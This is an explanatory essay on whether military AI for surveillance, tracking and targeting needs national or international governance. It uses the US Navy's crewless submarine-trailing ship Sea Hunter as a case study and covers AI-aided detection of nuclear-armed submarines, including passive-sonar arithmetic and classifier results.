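# Military AI for Surveillance, Tracking and Targeting as a National or an International Governance Problem

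## What makes a military AI problem national or international

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to watch large areas, follow particular ships, vehicles and people, and choose what to attack. Some of these machines run for days without instructions. A country can write rules for its own machines, and countries can also agree on rules with one another, so for any given problem someone has to work out which kind of rule would help. For example, the United States built Sea Hunter, a ship with no crew, to find foreign submarines and stay close to them. When such a ship follows a submarine across an ocean, the question is whether its own country's rules or internationally agreed rules should govern it.

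Under current law, a military vessel at sea is mostly subject to the rules of the country that sent it. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea divides the water into zones. A coastal state has a territorial sea of up to 12 nautical miles. Foreign ships may pass through it if they do nothing against the state's peace or security, and gathering information that harms its defence breaks that condition. The exclusive economic zone extends out to 200 nautical miles. The coastal state controls fish, oil and other resources there, but everyone else may sail and fly with "due regard" for its rights. The high seas lie beyond that zone, and no state may claim sovereignty over them. A warship there has complete immunity from every state except its own, according to Tufts University's *Sovereign Immunity*.

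Crewless vessels are hard to classify because the convention defines a warship as one under a commissioned officer's command and "manned by a crew" under military discipline. A commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, sets out the argument that crewless craft may not even be ships, because the convention requires ships to have crews. Marine Technology News (2025) gives the opposing argument that the drafters took crews for granted and wrote the clause to keep naval crews under state control, after a history of privateering (private ships raiding with a government's licence). On that reading, a crewless vessel could qualify as a warship, and the British defence ministry has taken this view. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, report that the United States treats such craft as ships in at least some circumstances and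 claims immunity for those on government service, and that Britain registered 23 as vessels in 2021 alone. They do not think the practice of a few allies is enough yet to make customary law.

### From watching to attacking

Surveillance means watching an area. Tracking means keeping contact with one object as it moves, and targeting means choosing and preparing an object or person for attack. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, divides the sequence more finely, into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The phrase grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, the service's chief of staff. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts his forecast that within the first quarter of the 21st century it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target anything that moves" on the Earth's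 surface.

Finding means detecting something that may matter. Satellites, radars and drones collect more data than analysts can go through. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes how software now processes this data. Image-recognition models pick out vehicles and structures, and language models read messages and social media posts. Platforms such as Palantir's MetaConstellation merge the feeds and, according to the company, alert operators when a condition the operators have set is met.

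Fixing an object means confirming what and where it is precisely enough to attack it. AI helps by comparing signals from several sensors. Tracking means following the object without interruption. If operators lose track of it, they may have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again first, which is one reason a machine that can watch continuously is appealing.

At the target step, staff decide what effect they want, match a weapon to it, estimate the damage to civilians, check the no-strike list and obtain approval. Software can nominate targets and rank the options. The engage step is the attack. At the assess step, staff check whether the attack worked, again using image analysis.

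It matters which of these steps the machine does alone. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a machine tracking a target a person has already identified is much less troubling than a machine that finds the target and then hands the tracking to a person. In the second case, software has judged what the object is before anyone looks.

The steps also need not happen on the same machine. US Air Force doctrine encourages commanders to draw on aircraft not built for intelligence work, weapon systems and even munitions, and to pass identities and locations over common data links. A crewless, unarmed ship can therefore find, fix and track a submarine so that a patrol aircraft can attack it with a torpedo, which means a submarine captain can't assume that an unarmed ship is harmless.

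*The LLM Mirage* (2026) concludes from this that target-recognition software functions in law as a means of warfare, whether it runs in a missile, a drone or a data centre. This seems right for software whose purpose is to prepare attacks. The conclusion is harder to apply to a general-purpose sensor, since almost any good map or camera could contribute to a strike.

### How a machine ends up outside its plan

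Autonomy is a machine's ability to carry out a task, including changing course or method, without a person directing each step. It comes in degrees, and a machine may have a lot of autonomy in navigation but none in using weapons. People limit it by setting mission parameters before launch: the area, duration, types of target and number of attacks. A system can exceed what those people specified or had in mind in three different ways.

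An order to follow a submarine doesn't limit where the ship can go. If the submarine enters a third country's economic zone, the ship will follow it there even when every component is working as designed. In effect, the planners have let the submarine's captain choose the area of operations. They could set a boundary at which the ship must turn back, but a captain who learned where it was could escape by crossing it.

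**Interference or error takes the machine off its route.** Jamming blocks a navigation or control signal, and spoofing replaces it with a false one. A spoofed drone can cross a border while its instruments show it still inside. A programmed boundary is then of little use because it depends on the same false position. The jammer's operator may not have intended the crossing, since much electronic warfare, as Lundgren and Wood note, affects a whole area and is difficult or impossible to aim tightly at military objects. Governments listed more ordinary causes in their submissions for the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025): technical failure, design flaws, cyberattack, and behaviour "diverging from design parameters".

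**People put the output to uses nobody planned.** This can happen even when the machine stays within every limit. The US Air Force doctrine describes analysts running recorded sensor data backwards to trace a target to the camp it came from, which proved useful in Iraq and Afghanistan. Lundgren and Wood imagine missile-armed drones that find enemy positions on a reconnaissance-only flight and are then switched to strike by their human overseers. Similarly, a record of one submarine's movements, collected for safety or training, could later show a planner where to wait for it. Preventing such uses would require limits on the data and the people holding it, because tighter limits on the machine would have no effect.

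None of the three failures requires a machine with aims of its own. A fairly simple autopilot with a tracking sensor could fail in all three ways. Lundgren and Wood even call it settled that machines only execute processes and never make decisions in a legally or ethically relevant sense, but the point here doesn't depend on whether they are right.

### Four tests

Four tests help to sort the problems that a country can handle with its own rules from those that need agreement with others.

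1. Does the harm fall on other countries? Smoke from a factory drifts over the border.
2. Does the activity take place where no state rules? Trawlers from a dozen countries fish the same stretch of open ocean.
3. Does one state's restraint depend on others'? A shop that closes on Sundays loses customers to the one across the street.
4. Does the technology spread beyond one state's control? Once a newspaper prints a recipe, the cook cannot take it back.

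The test about ungoverned places needs a qualification. The high seas have law, and a ship there remains under its own country's rules. But no local authority can impose one set of rules on everybody, so two navies with incompatible rules can meet there without either breaking its own.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how, for AI in general, one nation loosens its rules to gain an advantage, others follow, and safety standards fall everywhere. With military AI, states also fear losing a war, and several governments told the United Nations that they worry about an arms race. But "we cannot stop unless they do" is also a convenient claim for a defence ministry to make. Restraint is an international problem only if it would really put a state at a disadvantage that a rival's matching restraint would remove. If a safeguard has little downside, or makes a force more effective,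 a state has reason to adopt it whatever other states do.

The same United Nations report records the observation that no multilateral framework controls the spread of weapons that use AI. Some governments worry most about armed groups. These groups don't sign treaties, so an agreement between governments could help only indirectly, for instance by committing the countries that make the components to control who buys them.

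### Harm abroad is not yet a case for a treaty

The test about harm is not enough on its own, because a problem whose effects cross a border may still have a national solution. A state whose drones stray into a neighbour's airspace can fly them further from the border, ground them when jamming is heavy, or pay for the damage they cause, all without any other state's consent. States already have some duty to pay. Under Article 31 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a state is responsible for loss or damage that its warships and other non-commercial government ships cause to a coastal state by breaking the rules. This duty also comes from a treaty, but the treaty already exists, and applying it to crewless ships may require only agreement that they count as ships.

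New agreements also have drawbacks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists lost sovereignty, less room to experiment with different rules, and long negotiations between countries that want different things. It leaves open where coordination is required. In *Architecture Without an Architect*, Chesterman (2026) thinks AI mostly speeds up and transforms activities that already fall under somebody's jurisdiction. He treats the gaps he sees, such as the old maritime definition of a ship as "manned", as reasons to amend particular laws.

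The argument for international governance is that unilateral restraint lasts only as long as a government wants it to, and that compensation cannot repair some harms, such as a collision with a nuclear-powered submarine during a crisis. Chesterman also grants that some regimes have to be global to work at all, especially against actors who can move or hide their location.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one: where the harm occurs, who can prevent it, and who can enforce a rule. Suppose the crewless ship, still following its submarine, enters a third country's territorial sea and hits a fishing boat.

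- The harm falls on the boat's crew and on the coastal state.
- The navy that set the mission parameters could have prevented it, and so perhaps could the firm that wrote the collision-avoidance software. The coastal state could not. Article 21 of the United Nations convention bars it from regulating the "design, construction, manning or equipment" of foreign ships, except to apply generally accepted international standards.
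- Enforcement falls mainly to the country that sent the ship. If the ship counts as a warship and ignores the coastal state's rules on passage, the coastal state may order it to leave at once. It may also claim damages from the sending state, but the ship keeps its immunity from arrest.

In this example, one country suffers the harm and another is able to prevent it. A treaty may still be unnecessary, because the sending state may have its own reasons to avoid collisions. It could lose the ship, and it would have to explain what happened. The problem is harder when the state that could prevent a harm benefits from leaving things as they are. Chesterman similarly describes the problem of global AI governance as a question of who has both the capacity and the incentive to make and enforce rules.

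### Humanitarian law and weapons reviews

Some international rules are applied nationally. One example is international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) summarises it as requiring attackers to distinguish military objectives from civilians, take feasible precautions before attacking, and ensure that expected civilian harm is not excessive in relation to the military advantage (the rule of proportionality).

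Governments at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without an operator's intervention, already agree that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) reports that they also agree that people remain responsible for decisions to use them, because accountability cannot be transferred to a machine.

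A weapons review is a state's own legal check of a new weapon, means or method of warfare before its forces use it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires every state that has joined the protocol to carry out these reviews. The reviewers ask whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Lundgren and Wood argue that an AI weapon able to rewrite its own programming in the field could not lawfully pass, because no one could test in advance what it would become. But the state that wants the weapon also carries out the review, so how strict the review is depends heavily on that state.

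Neither body of rules fits the ship tracking the submarine very well. It attacks nothing in peacetime, so the duties of distinction and proportionality do not arise. A weapons review could come earlier, while the navy is developing the ship, but only if an unarmed tracker counts as a means of warfare. If it does not, only the law of the sea and the navy's orders govern the ship.

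## Sea Hunter, a crewless ship built to follow submarines

If a navy's own orders are most of what governs a crewless tracking ship, it matters which decisions those orders can settle and which they leave to software. Sea Hunter is the best-documented case. It came out of the Anti-Submarine Warfare Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) programme, which DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for high-risk research, started in 2010. The agency was worried about diesel-electric submarines, which run on batteries when submerged and make very little noise at low speed. They are also fairly cheap. Government Executive's *Defense Christens First Robot Ghost Ship* (2016) put the price at $200 million to $300 million each, and counted 17 in Iran's fleet and 53 in China's.

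### From research project to fleet

Six companies, including QinetiQ and SAIC, won contracts for the first phase. QinetiQ received $2 million to work on a vessel that could track quiet submarines worldwide, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Unmanned surface vessel able to track quiet enemy submarines* (2010). Shephard Media's *SAIC to develop autonomous unmanned surface vessel concept for DARPA* gives the aim as a continuous track of a submarine "over its entire operational deployment". In its call for bids on the later phases, *ASW Continuous Trail Unmanned Vessel (ACTUV) Phases 2 through 4* (2011), DARPA asked for a "continuous overt trail of threat submarines". "Overt" means that the submarine's crew is supposed to know the ship is there.

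SAIC won the contract for the later phases in 2012, and the part of the company that held it became Leidos the next year. DARPA had expected a craft that would ride mostly underwater. The company instead proposed a trimaran, which has a central hull with an outrigger on each side, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Robot ship moves through system tests*. The Defense Department christened Sea Hunter in April 2016. It is 132 feet long, reaches 27 knots, and carries fuel for up to 70 days.

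In January 2018 DARPA handed the ship to the Office of Naval Research, the US Navy's science arm. The first hull had cost $23 million, according to *SEA HUNTER and Maritime Autonomous Behaviors* by Barton and Brintzinghoffer (2018), two managers at Leidos, which already had a contract for a second. The second ship, Seahawk, went to the Western Pacific with Sea Hunter and two other crewless ships in 2023, Breaking Defense reports. In January 2026 a Navy commander said Sea Hunter and Seahawk would no longer be experimental, according to Military Times' *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (2026).

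That September Leidos announced that Seahawk was operating with the aircraft carrier Theodore Roosevelt and its escorts. According to the announcement, carried in Seapower's *Leidos autonomy earns its place at RIMPAC and with carrier strike group* (2026), Sea Hunter had also sailed autonomously for more than 2,000 nautical miles from Pearl Harbor to San Diego. In October the acting Navy secretary, Hung Cao, confirmed that a medium-sized crewless ship had deployed with the carrier group, the first to do so. The Navy would not name the model when Vincent asked (*US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*, 2026), but it was very probably Seahawk.

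The Navy intends to buy Sea Hunter's successors from a competitive market. Gassler and Trinque (2026), in *Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, told a Senate subcommittee that the service had cancelled its previous programme and that companies whose vessels succeed in demonstrations at sea will become eligible for contracts. They want the first vessels in fiscal year 2027. In May the U.S. Navy (2026) picked seven companies for the demonstrations, including Leidos. The ships will carry sensors, radio relays or weapons in standard shipping containers. Gassler and Trinque list scouting, screening, harassment and attrition as jobs for crewless systems. Following one submarine for weeks is now at most one of many possible uses.

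### How the ship would follow a submarine

Naval Technology's *SAIC's design for the ACTUV is fully modular* describes the sequence of steps SAIC planned. The steps overlap, and the ship would repeat most of them for as long as it followed a submarine.

1. **Detect.** The ship waits in a patrol area called a loiter box until an anti-submarine commander sends it towards a contact that some other sensor has picked up. As it approaches, it searches with a medium-frequency sonar that can listen for sounds or send out pulses and wait for echoes.
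2. **Classify.** Close in, a very high-frequency sonar makes an acoustic image of the object, and the ship sends the result to the commander. Magnetic sensors on a towed line add information about what the submarine is doing.
3. **Estimate position and speed.** The delay of an echo gives the distance. Sound travels at about 1,500 metres per second in seawater, so an echo from a kilometre away returns after 1.3 seconds. A series of distances and directions gives the submarine's course and speed.
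4. **Predict.** The software extends that course forward to estimate where the submarine will be next.
5. **Choose a course.** A path planner, which the robotics centre NREC developed, combines the mission's objectives with nautical charts.
6. **Avoid collisions.** Radar, a camera and the identification signals that larger ships broadcast show the surrounding traffic, and the software changes course to pass it safely.
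7. **Reacquire.** If the echoes stop, the ship has to search outwards from the last known position, starting in the direction the submarine was heading.

People set the loiter box, the objectives, the charts and any forbidden areas in advance. While the ship trails a submarine, the commander decides whether to have other forces attack it or to keep following in the hope that its captain will give up and go home. A remote operator answers radio calls from other vessels and can take over the steering, for example in a harbour. The software handles the rest, including every ordinary change of course and speed. A DARPA manager told reporters that the human is "in control, but not joy sticking the vessel around" (Fortune, 2016). In SAIC's plan, one operator could oversee several ships, reading brief periodic reports and issuing occasional commands.

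### What the trials showed

Most of the testing was about avoiding collisions. By 2014 Leidos had run about 26,000 simulations in which one other vessel got in the ship's way while meeting, crossing or overtaking it, according to Army Recognition's *Leidos completes at sea testing of prototype maritime autonomy system*. The company also put the software on a 42-foot workboat and ran more than 100 tests on the water. In one, the boat travelled the busy 35-mile route from Biloxi to Pascagoula, Mississippi, and back while the people on board only watched.

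In 2017, Sea Hunter passed three increasingly difficult tests of whether it followed the collision rules. It later sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back, about 5,000 nautical miles. Shephard Media's *Sea Hunter achieves new milestone for autonomy* reports that it had no crew, but that people from an escort vessel boarded it briefly to check the engines and electrical systems. The voyage is good evidence that the navigation software works, but weaker evidence that a ship can run for two months without a mechanic.

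There is much less evidence for trailing. Tucker (2015) reported for the news site Defense One that in early 2015 the workboat followed another boat at a distance of one kilometre. It used commercial radar, which can't detect anything underwater, so the target must have been on the surface. (The Washington Times (2015) described the same trials as a test of the 132-foot ship, which Leidos was still building.) The trials showed that the software could follow a moving object at a distance while avoiding others. They did not test whether it could detect a quiet submarine through layers of water that bend sound while the submarine's captain tried to get away. DARPA's *ACTUV* had listed "autonomous interactions with an intelligent adversary" among the programme's goals.

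When the programme ended, DARPA's *ACTUV “Sea Hunter” Prototype Transitions to Office of Naval Research* (2018) listed the collision tests, a joint test with a towed device that lifts sensors into the air, and a trial with mine-clearing equipment, but no trail of a real submarine. Seapower reported that the Naval Undersea Warfare Center supported a 2019 demonstration of an "advanced sensor" on the ship, which hints at submarine work. The Navy may also have run secret trials. The information that it and Leidos have made public shows that the ship can cope with traffic, but not whether it can keep following a submarine.

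### The submarine sets the route

Suppose the ship loses contact with a submarine moving at 12 knots. After *t* hours, the submarine could be anywhere within 12*t* nautical miles of where the ship last heard it, an area of π(12*t*)² square nautical miles. After two hours, the radius is 24 nautical miles and the area is about 1,810 square nautical miles. After four hours, the area is about 7,240 square nautical miles, because it grows with the square of the time.

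Suppose the ship's sonar could detect a quiet submarine up to 5 nautical miles away on either side at its full speed of 27 knots, which is a generous assumption. The ship would then cover 270 square nautical miles an hour. After about 18 minutes, the circle would be growing faster than the ship could search.

Real searches should do better, since searchers would know roughly where the submarine was heading and could use aircraft. Twelve knots is also fast for a diesel-electric submarine and would soon drain its battery. At 4 knots, the circle it could reach in two hours covers only about 200 square nautical miles. Still, the calculation shows why DARPA wanted an unbroken trail and why the ship has to stay close.

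A long trail can also cover a great distance. Thirty days at 12 knots comes to 8,640 nautical miles, and Sea Hunter's published range at that speed is 10,000. This leaves 1,360 nautical miles for reaching the submarine and getting home, so a trail that long would probably need a refuelling plan. At lower speeds the fuel lasts much longer. A Leidos manager told the U.S. Naval Institute that at 8 knots the ship could sail from San Diego to Sydney and back, and then on to Japan, without refuelling. Fuel therefore does little to limit where a month-long trail might lead. A submarine that left the Chinese coast could lead the ship past the Philippines and Indonesia to Australia, along a route that no planner had chosen.

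A geographic limit would stop this, and the software can already apply one. Leidos lists "Keep Out Zone avoidance" among Seahawk's functions, which means the ship steers around areas people have marked. How much this hinders the mission depends on which areas they mark.

Keeping out of foreign territorial seas would restrict the ship fairly little. It would lose submarines that stay close to a coast and would have to wait outside for those leaving port. Keeping out of every foreign economic zone would restrict it far more. The Persian Gulf is too narrow to have any water beyond those zones, so the ship could not follow an Iranian submarine there at all. Elsewhere, if a submarine captain entered a zone to escape, the Navy would face the 1,810-square-mile search two hours later, with much of the area closed to its ship.

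The ship could instead stop at the line and wait for a person to approve each crossing. If the decision took ten minutes, a 12-knot submarine would have moved 2 nautical miles, and the search area would be under 13 square nautical miles. The Navy would need a working satellite link and an officer with the authority to decide, but it would lose track of few submarines this way. GPS jamming would not necessarily disable this limit, since Leidos reports that the software has followed a planned route without GPS, but spoofing still could.

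### Who keeps the look-out?

The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea apply to vessels of every country on the high seas. Rule 5 requires every vessel to keep "a proper look-out by sight and hearing" at all times, and to use all other suitable means. Sailors on the bridge have traditionally done this. Fletcher and colleagues point out that sight has come to include radar, and hearing has come to include loudspeakers. They think sensors could reasonably meet the requirement if a remote operator acts as the look-out.

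Sight matters because a vessel's duties depend on what the other vessel is doing. A trawler with its nets out hangs up two black cones, point to point. A ship that can't manoeuvre hangs up two black balls, and other ships must keep clear of it. Radar shows both only as echoes. DARPA's *Wanted* (2015) asked for technology that could serve as an automated look-out. According to Army Recognition's *DARPA issues RFI for ACTUV and future unmanned surface vessel programs*, the request included software to recognise these shapes and ships' navigation lights, so DARPA evidently did not think radar was enough.

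Designers argue that good sensors and collision-avoidance software make accidents less likely than a human look-out does. Fletcher and colleagues expect courts to find this argument less persuasive, citing a precedent that "overreliance on technology will not satisfy the principles of good seamanship". They expect courts to hold a remote operator, or the ship's own software, to the same standard as a look-out on a crewed ship.

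Rule 5's requirement to keep a look-out "at all times" may be harder to meet. An operator who supervises several ships through occasional reports isn't doing that in any ordinary sense. Either the software counts as the look-out, or the ship breaks the rule whenever the operator is busy with another ship. A navy could assign one person to watch live video from each ship, but that would use up many of the people it hoped to free up, and the constant transmissions could reveal the ship's position.

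Following a submarine can also conflict with avoiding collisions, because a ship that turns away from a ferry may lose the submarine. Barton and Brintzinghoffer list "COLREGS in the context of a goal" (COLREGS are the rules for preventing collisions at sea) and a "tolerable level of risk" among the things to consider. Someone has to decide before launch how much risk to a ferry is acceptable to keep following a submarine, and the ferry's passengers have no say in that decision.

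### Navies already do this with crews

Navies were trailing each other's submarines long before Sea Hunter, and a destroyer that follows a submarine also goes where the submarine goes. DARPA's Ellison Urban said in 2015 that the United States was using expensive nuclear-powered submarines to trail other submarines. Later that year, a Chinese submarine trailed the carrier USS Ronald Reagan off Japan and simulated a missile attack on it. If those trails were lawful, removing the crew arguably doesn't make them unlawful, so long as the crewless vessel has the same legal status as a ship.

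The reply is mostly right about the law, but it leaves out the price. Naval Technology's *US Navy’s Sea Hunter, an Autonomous Submarine Tracker Vessel* gives estimates of $15,000 to $20,000 a day to operate the ship, against $700,000 for a destroyer. A 30-day trail would then cost up to $600,000 instead of $21 million. At $23 million a ship, the Navy could buy one for each of the 70 Iranian and Chinese submarines in the 2016 count for about $1.6 billion, roughly the cost of six or seven of those submarines. These estimates may be too low because they describe a prototype, and an escort like the one on the Hawaii voyage would cancel much of the saving. But even at several times the price, a navy that now has to choose which submarines to follow could follow most of them. Trailing would become routine, and there would be more near misses.

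A captain on the scene can sense that an encounter is turning dangerous and break it off, and a tired crew eventually has to go home. A crewless ship keeps going until its orders, fuel or machinery stop it, and its owners have less reason to call it back. DARPA's Scott Littlefield said in 2016 that the Navy could send such a ship into situations where it would not be willing to put a crew. Gassler and Trinque likewise expect the successors to accept more risk than crewed ships. The other side may also be more willing to ram or disable a ship with nobody on it, although Littlefield warned that an attack would be a "provocative act". Both navies could therefore take more risks, even though the submarine still has dozens of people aboard.

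### Sea Hunter and the four tests

The ship can harm other countries, but the navy that sends it can prevent most of that harm by marking keep-out zones, requiring permission for crossings and paying for a better lookout.

Sea Hunter would spend much of its time in waters that no state governs. Countries already share a set of collision rules for ships at sea, but they have not agreed on what "look-out" means for a vessel with nobody aboard. They need to agree because a trawler's skipper has to know how an approaching ship will behave, whoever owns it. An amendment to the rules or an official interpretation would probably be enough.

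A navy has its own reasons to avoid collisions, whatever its rivals do. But if it turns back when a submarine it is trailing enters a foreign zone, it loses track of that submarine and gets nothing in return unless its rivals also hold back from trailing its own submarines. An international agreement could therefore achieve something that a national rule can't, especially where the submarines carry the missiles a state would need to retaliate after a nuclear attack. The draft rules on autonomous weapons under discussion in Geneva would not help, because they leave out unarmed systems.

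The technology is already spreading. Sea Hunter's navigation system uses only commercially developed parts, according to the U.S. Naval Institute, and China was building copies of the ship by 2020. The sonar is probably harder to copy than the hull, so export controls on it might slow the spread. The United States also has some influence over how other navies use crewless ships, since they are likely to cite American practice when their ships start following American submarines.

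## AI and the search for nuclear-armed submarines

DARPA designed Sea Hunter to follow diesel-electric submarines, which mainly threaten ships. More is at stake when the submarine carries long-range nuclear missiles. *Will science and technology make the oceans transparent?* (Williams, 2020) explains that countries put nuclear weapons at sea so that an enemy knows some warheads are hidden there and that an attack will bring retaliation. The ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability.

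Airfields and missile silos are in fixed locations, so an attacker could hope to destroy all of them within an hour. An attacker would first have to find a submerged submarine. China's Jin-class boats have 12 missile tubes each, according to *Chinese Submarine Warfare*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence institute. An attacker who sank five of the six known boats would still face up to 12 missiles from the last one.

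If the United States or China found a reliable way to detect the other's missile submarines, countries that took no part in the search would also be at risk. Britain carries all its nuclear weapons on four submarines, and a method that worked against American submarines would probably work against British ones. Countries without nuclear weapons would suffer the fallout if a government fired first because it feared losing its submarines. Even if the method did not work, a government that believed its submarines were exposed would act on that belief. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* describes a slower effect. States agree to cut their land-based missiles and bombers partly because they trust their submarines to survive, so doubts about the submarines could make them keep those weapons.

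### How far away a sensor can hear

Passive sonar listens for a submarine without sending out pulses that would reveal the listener. Weinberg and van der Merwe (2025), in *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance*, use the standard passive sonar equation to work out where sensors should go:

SE = SL − TL − NL + AG − DT

Every term is in decibels, a scale on which 10 dB means ten times the power.

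- **SE (signal excess)** is what remains after the losses. The sensor reports a submarine when this is above zero.
- **SL (source level)** is how loud the submarine is, by convention at a distance of one metre.
- **TL (transmission loss)** is how much the sound weakens on its way to the sensor.
- **NL (noise level)** is the background sound at the sensor from ships, waves and animals.
- **AG (array gain)** is how much a group of underwater microphones, or hydrophones, suppresses that noise by listening in one direction. Weinberg and van der Merwe use a closely related term, the directivity index.
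- **DT (detection threshold)** is how far the signal must stand out from the noise to count as a detection, given how many false alarms the operators will accept.

In an example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, the source level is 110 dB, the noise 65, the array gain 20 and the detection threshold 5. The sensor can then detect the submarine if its sound loses no more than 110 − 65 + 20 − 5 = 60 dB on the way. If sound spreads evenly in all directions (spherical spreading), the loss over *r* metres is 20 log₁₀ *r*, which reaches 60 dB at 1,000 metres, so the detection range is 1 km.

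If better software improved detection by 6 dB, the sensor could tolerate 66 dB of loss instead of 60. This would double its range to about 2 km and quadruple the area it covers, from 3.1 to 12.5 square kilometres. Covering one million square kilometres, an area about the size of Egypt, would then take about 80,000 sensors instead of 318,000. These counts assume no overlap, but the circles would have to overlap to avoid gaps, which would take about a fifth more sensors. A submarine that became 6 dB quieter would cancel the improvement.

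The example leaves out false alarms, which can make a large network unusable. Suppose each of the 80,000 sensors makes one decision a second and wrongly reports a submarine once in a million decisions. The network would report about 6,900 nonexistent submarines a day. Operators can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for reporting a submarine, but this shortens each sensor's range. By Weinberg and van der Merwe's formula, a sensor needs about 1.9 dB more signal to cut false alarms from one in 10,000 decisions to one in a million while keeping a 50% chance of detecting its target, which reduces its range by about a fifth.

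Sound also doesn't spread evenly. Differences in temperature and pressure bend it, and a layer of deep water can act as a channel that carries it much further than the example assumes. In shallow water, the seabed absorbs much of the sound. One Chinese study estimated how far away American sonar could hear a slow submarine in the Miyako Strait, south-west of Okinawa. The estimates were 1 to 6 km for an array towed by a ship and 5 to 63 km for a large array on the seabed.

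Power and communications also limit undersea sensors. A sensor far from shore runs on a battery. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the sensor can send data only through a cable, a surface buoy or a sound signal that a submarine might hear.

### What AI adds

AI can't make a submarine louder or the sea quieter. It can get more out of the sound that arrives, and it can help with three jobs:

- **Classification** means telling a submarine from a trawler or a whale.
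- **Fusion** means combining weak evidence from many sensors. Each sensor can decide for itself and send a short report, or all of them can send their raw data to be combined before anyone decides. Pooling the raw data finds fainter targets but needs far more communication.
- **Routing** means sending drones and aircraft wherever another measurement would remove the most doubt.

The best-documented recent test of classification used surface ships. In *UniqueShip*, Hashemi, Stout and colleagues (2026) collected 2,460 hours of ship noise from two hydrophones off Canada's Pacific coast, all from vessels within 2 km. They trained models on a balanced part of the data to sort five-second clips into five groups: tugs, tankers, cargo ships, passenger ships and background noise. The best model was right 66.5 percent of the time on ships that were not in its training data, compared with 20 percent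 for guessing.

They then let clips from the same ship appear in both the training and test data, and the same model's score rose to 82.6 percent. On an older dataset, this mistake raised accuracy from 35 to 82 percent. The models were partly memorising individual ships, so a high score in this field means little unless the testers used different ships for training and testing.

More varied data helped more than longer recordings. Doubling the number of ships improved results by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the recording time improved them by about one point. This is a problem for navies searching for missile submarines, because they can't double the number of Chinese missile submarines available to record.

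Recognising one particular vessel is harder still. *ONCship* (2026) used about 4,521 hours of recordings, and its model identified the correct vessel just over 53 percent of the time. The correct vessel was among the model's top five predictions close to 70 percent of the time.

Results for detection look much better. *From Signals to Evidence* (2026) describes a system built on a language model that found all 1,440 targets in its test and raised no false alarms in 288 recordings without a target. But with only 288 such recordings, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 percent, which is 10,000 times the rate that produced 6,900 phantom submarines a day. The system's distance estimates were also off by 8.8 km on average, which is close enough to send an aircraft to look but probably not to aim a torpedo.

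In August 2025, engineers led by Meng Hao at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute published a design for a system that combines sonar buoys, underwater sensors, radar, and measurements of water temperature and salinity. According to Chen's South China Morning Post article *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%*, the system would cut a submarine's chance of escape to 5 percent. DW's *Could Chinese AI threaten Western submarines?* (2025) reports that in a computer simulation the system found its target in about 95 percent of cases, even when the submarine zigzagged or used decoys, but gives no rate of false alarms. RUSI points out that the simulation relied on several linked layers of sensors, so the result applies mainly to narrow passages and to waters the Chinese navy already controls.

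### Are the oceans becoming transparent?

Stupples, an electronics professor at City St George's, University of London, argues that submarines are becoming harder to hide. Radar satellites can pick up faint ripples and temperature changes that a submarine causes at the surface. Quantum magnetometers, which are very sensitive to magnetic fields, might in theory detect a steel hull from tens of kilometres away. Engineers can turn internet cables on the seabed into microphones by measuring tiny strains in the fibre. Hundreds of cheap crewless ships could carry sensors, and AI would continuously combine the data and predict where a submarine would go next. Stupples thinks that by the 2030s the oceans may be as open to sensors as the skies became to radar. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, an Australian group, had raised the same possibility earlier in *Transparent Oceans?* and warned that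 countering the new detection methods might prove impossible.

Stupples acknowledges that the vision is technically ambitious and that the ocean distorts signals. He also writes that Sea Hunter has shown it can track a diesel-electric submarine for long periods, a claim that goes beyond anything DARPA or the US Navy has published.

Stefanick, who has worked on undersea warfare since 1985, gives the fullest technical reply in *Undersea nuclear forces* (2025). The disturbance a submarine causes in the Earth's magnetic field is detectable at about 1 km, but it weakens with the cube of the distance, so at 30 km it is 27,000 times weaker than at 1 km. Some researchers claim a detection range of 6 km for quantum sensors. Stefanick finds no evidence that satellites can reliably track a submarine that stays deep and slow.

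That leaves sound as the way to find submarines, but they have become so quiet that they sometimes fail to hear each other. In 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic. The sea is also getting louder in places. Noise in the Barents Sea, where Russia keeps some of its missile submarines, has been rising by about 10 dB a decade as shipping grows. In the example above, 10 dB of extra noise would cut the detection range from 1 km to about 320 metres, and a 6 dB improvement in software would restore it to only about 630 metres. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) found that warming waters are also reducing detection ranges in most of the areas it examined.

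Decoys make submarines harder to find. The simplest is a loudspeaker that plays a recording of a submarine on a loop. Russia's Rubin design bureau has advertised an underwater drone called Surrogat that imitates a submarine and has a range of more than 1,400 km. AI could help the side hiding submarines as well as the side searching for them, by making the fake sounds more convincing.

Stefanick thinks AI probably helps the side hiding submarines more than the side searching for them. China and Russia keep their missile submarines in bastions, which are seas near home that they protect with aircraft, mines and sensors. The defender can run cables out from its own coast and train its software on years of recordings from the same spot. A foreign navy would have to do all this secretly, far from home.

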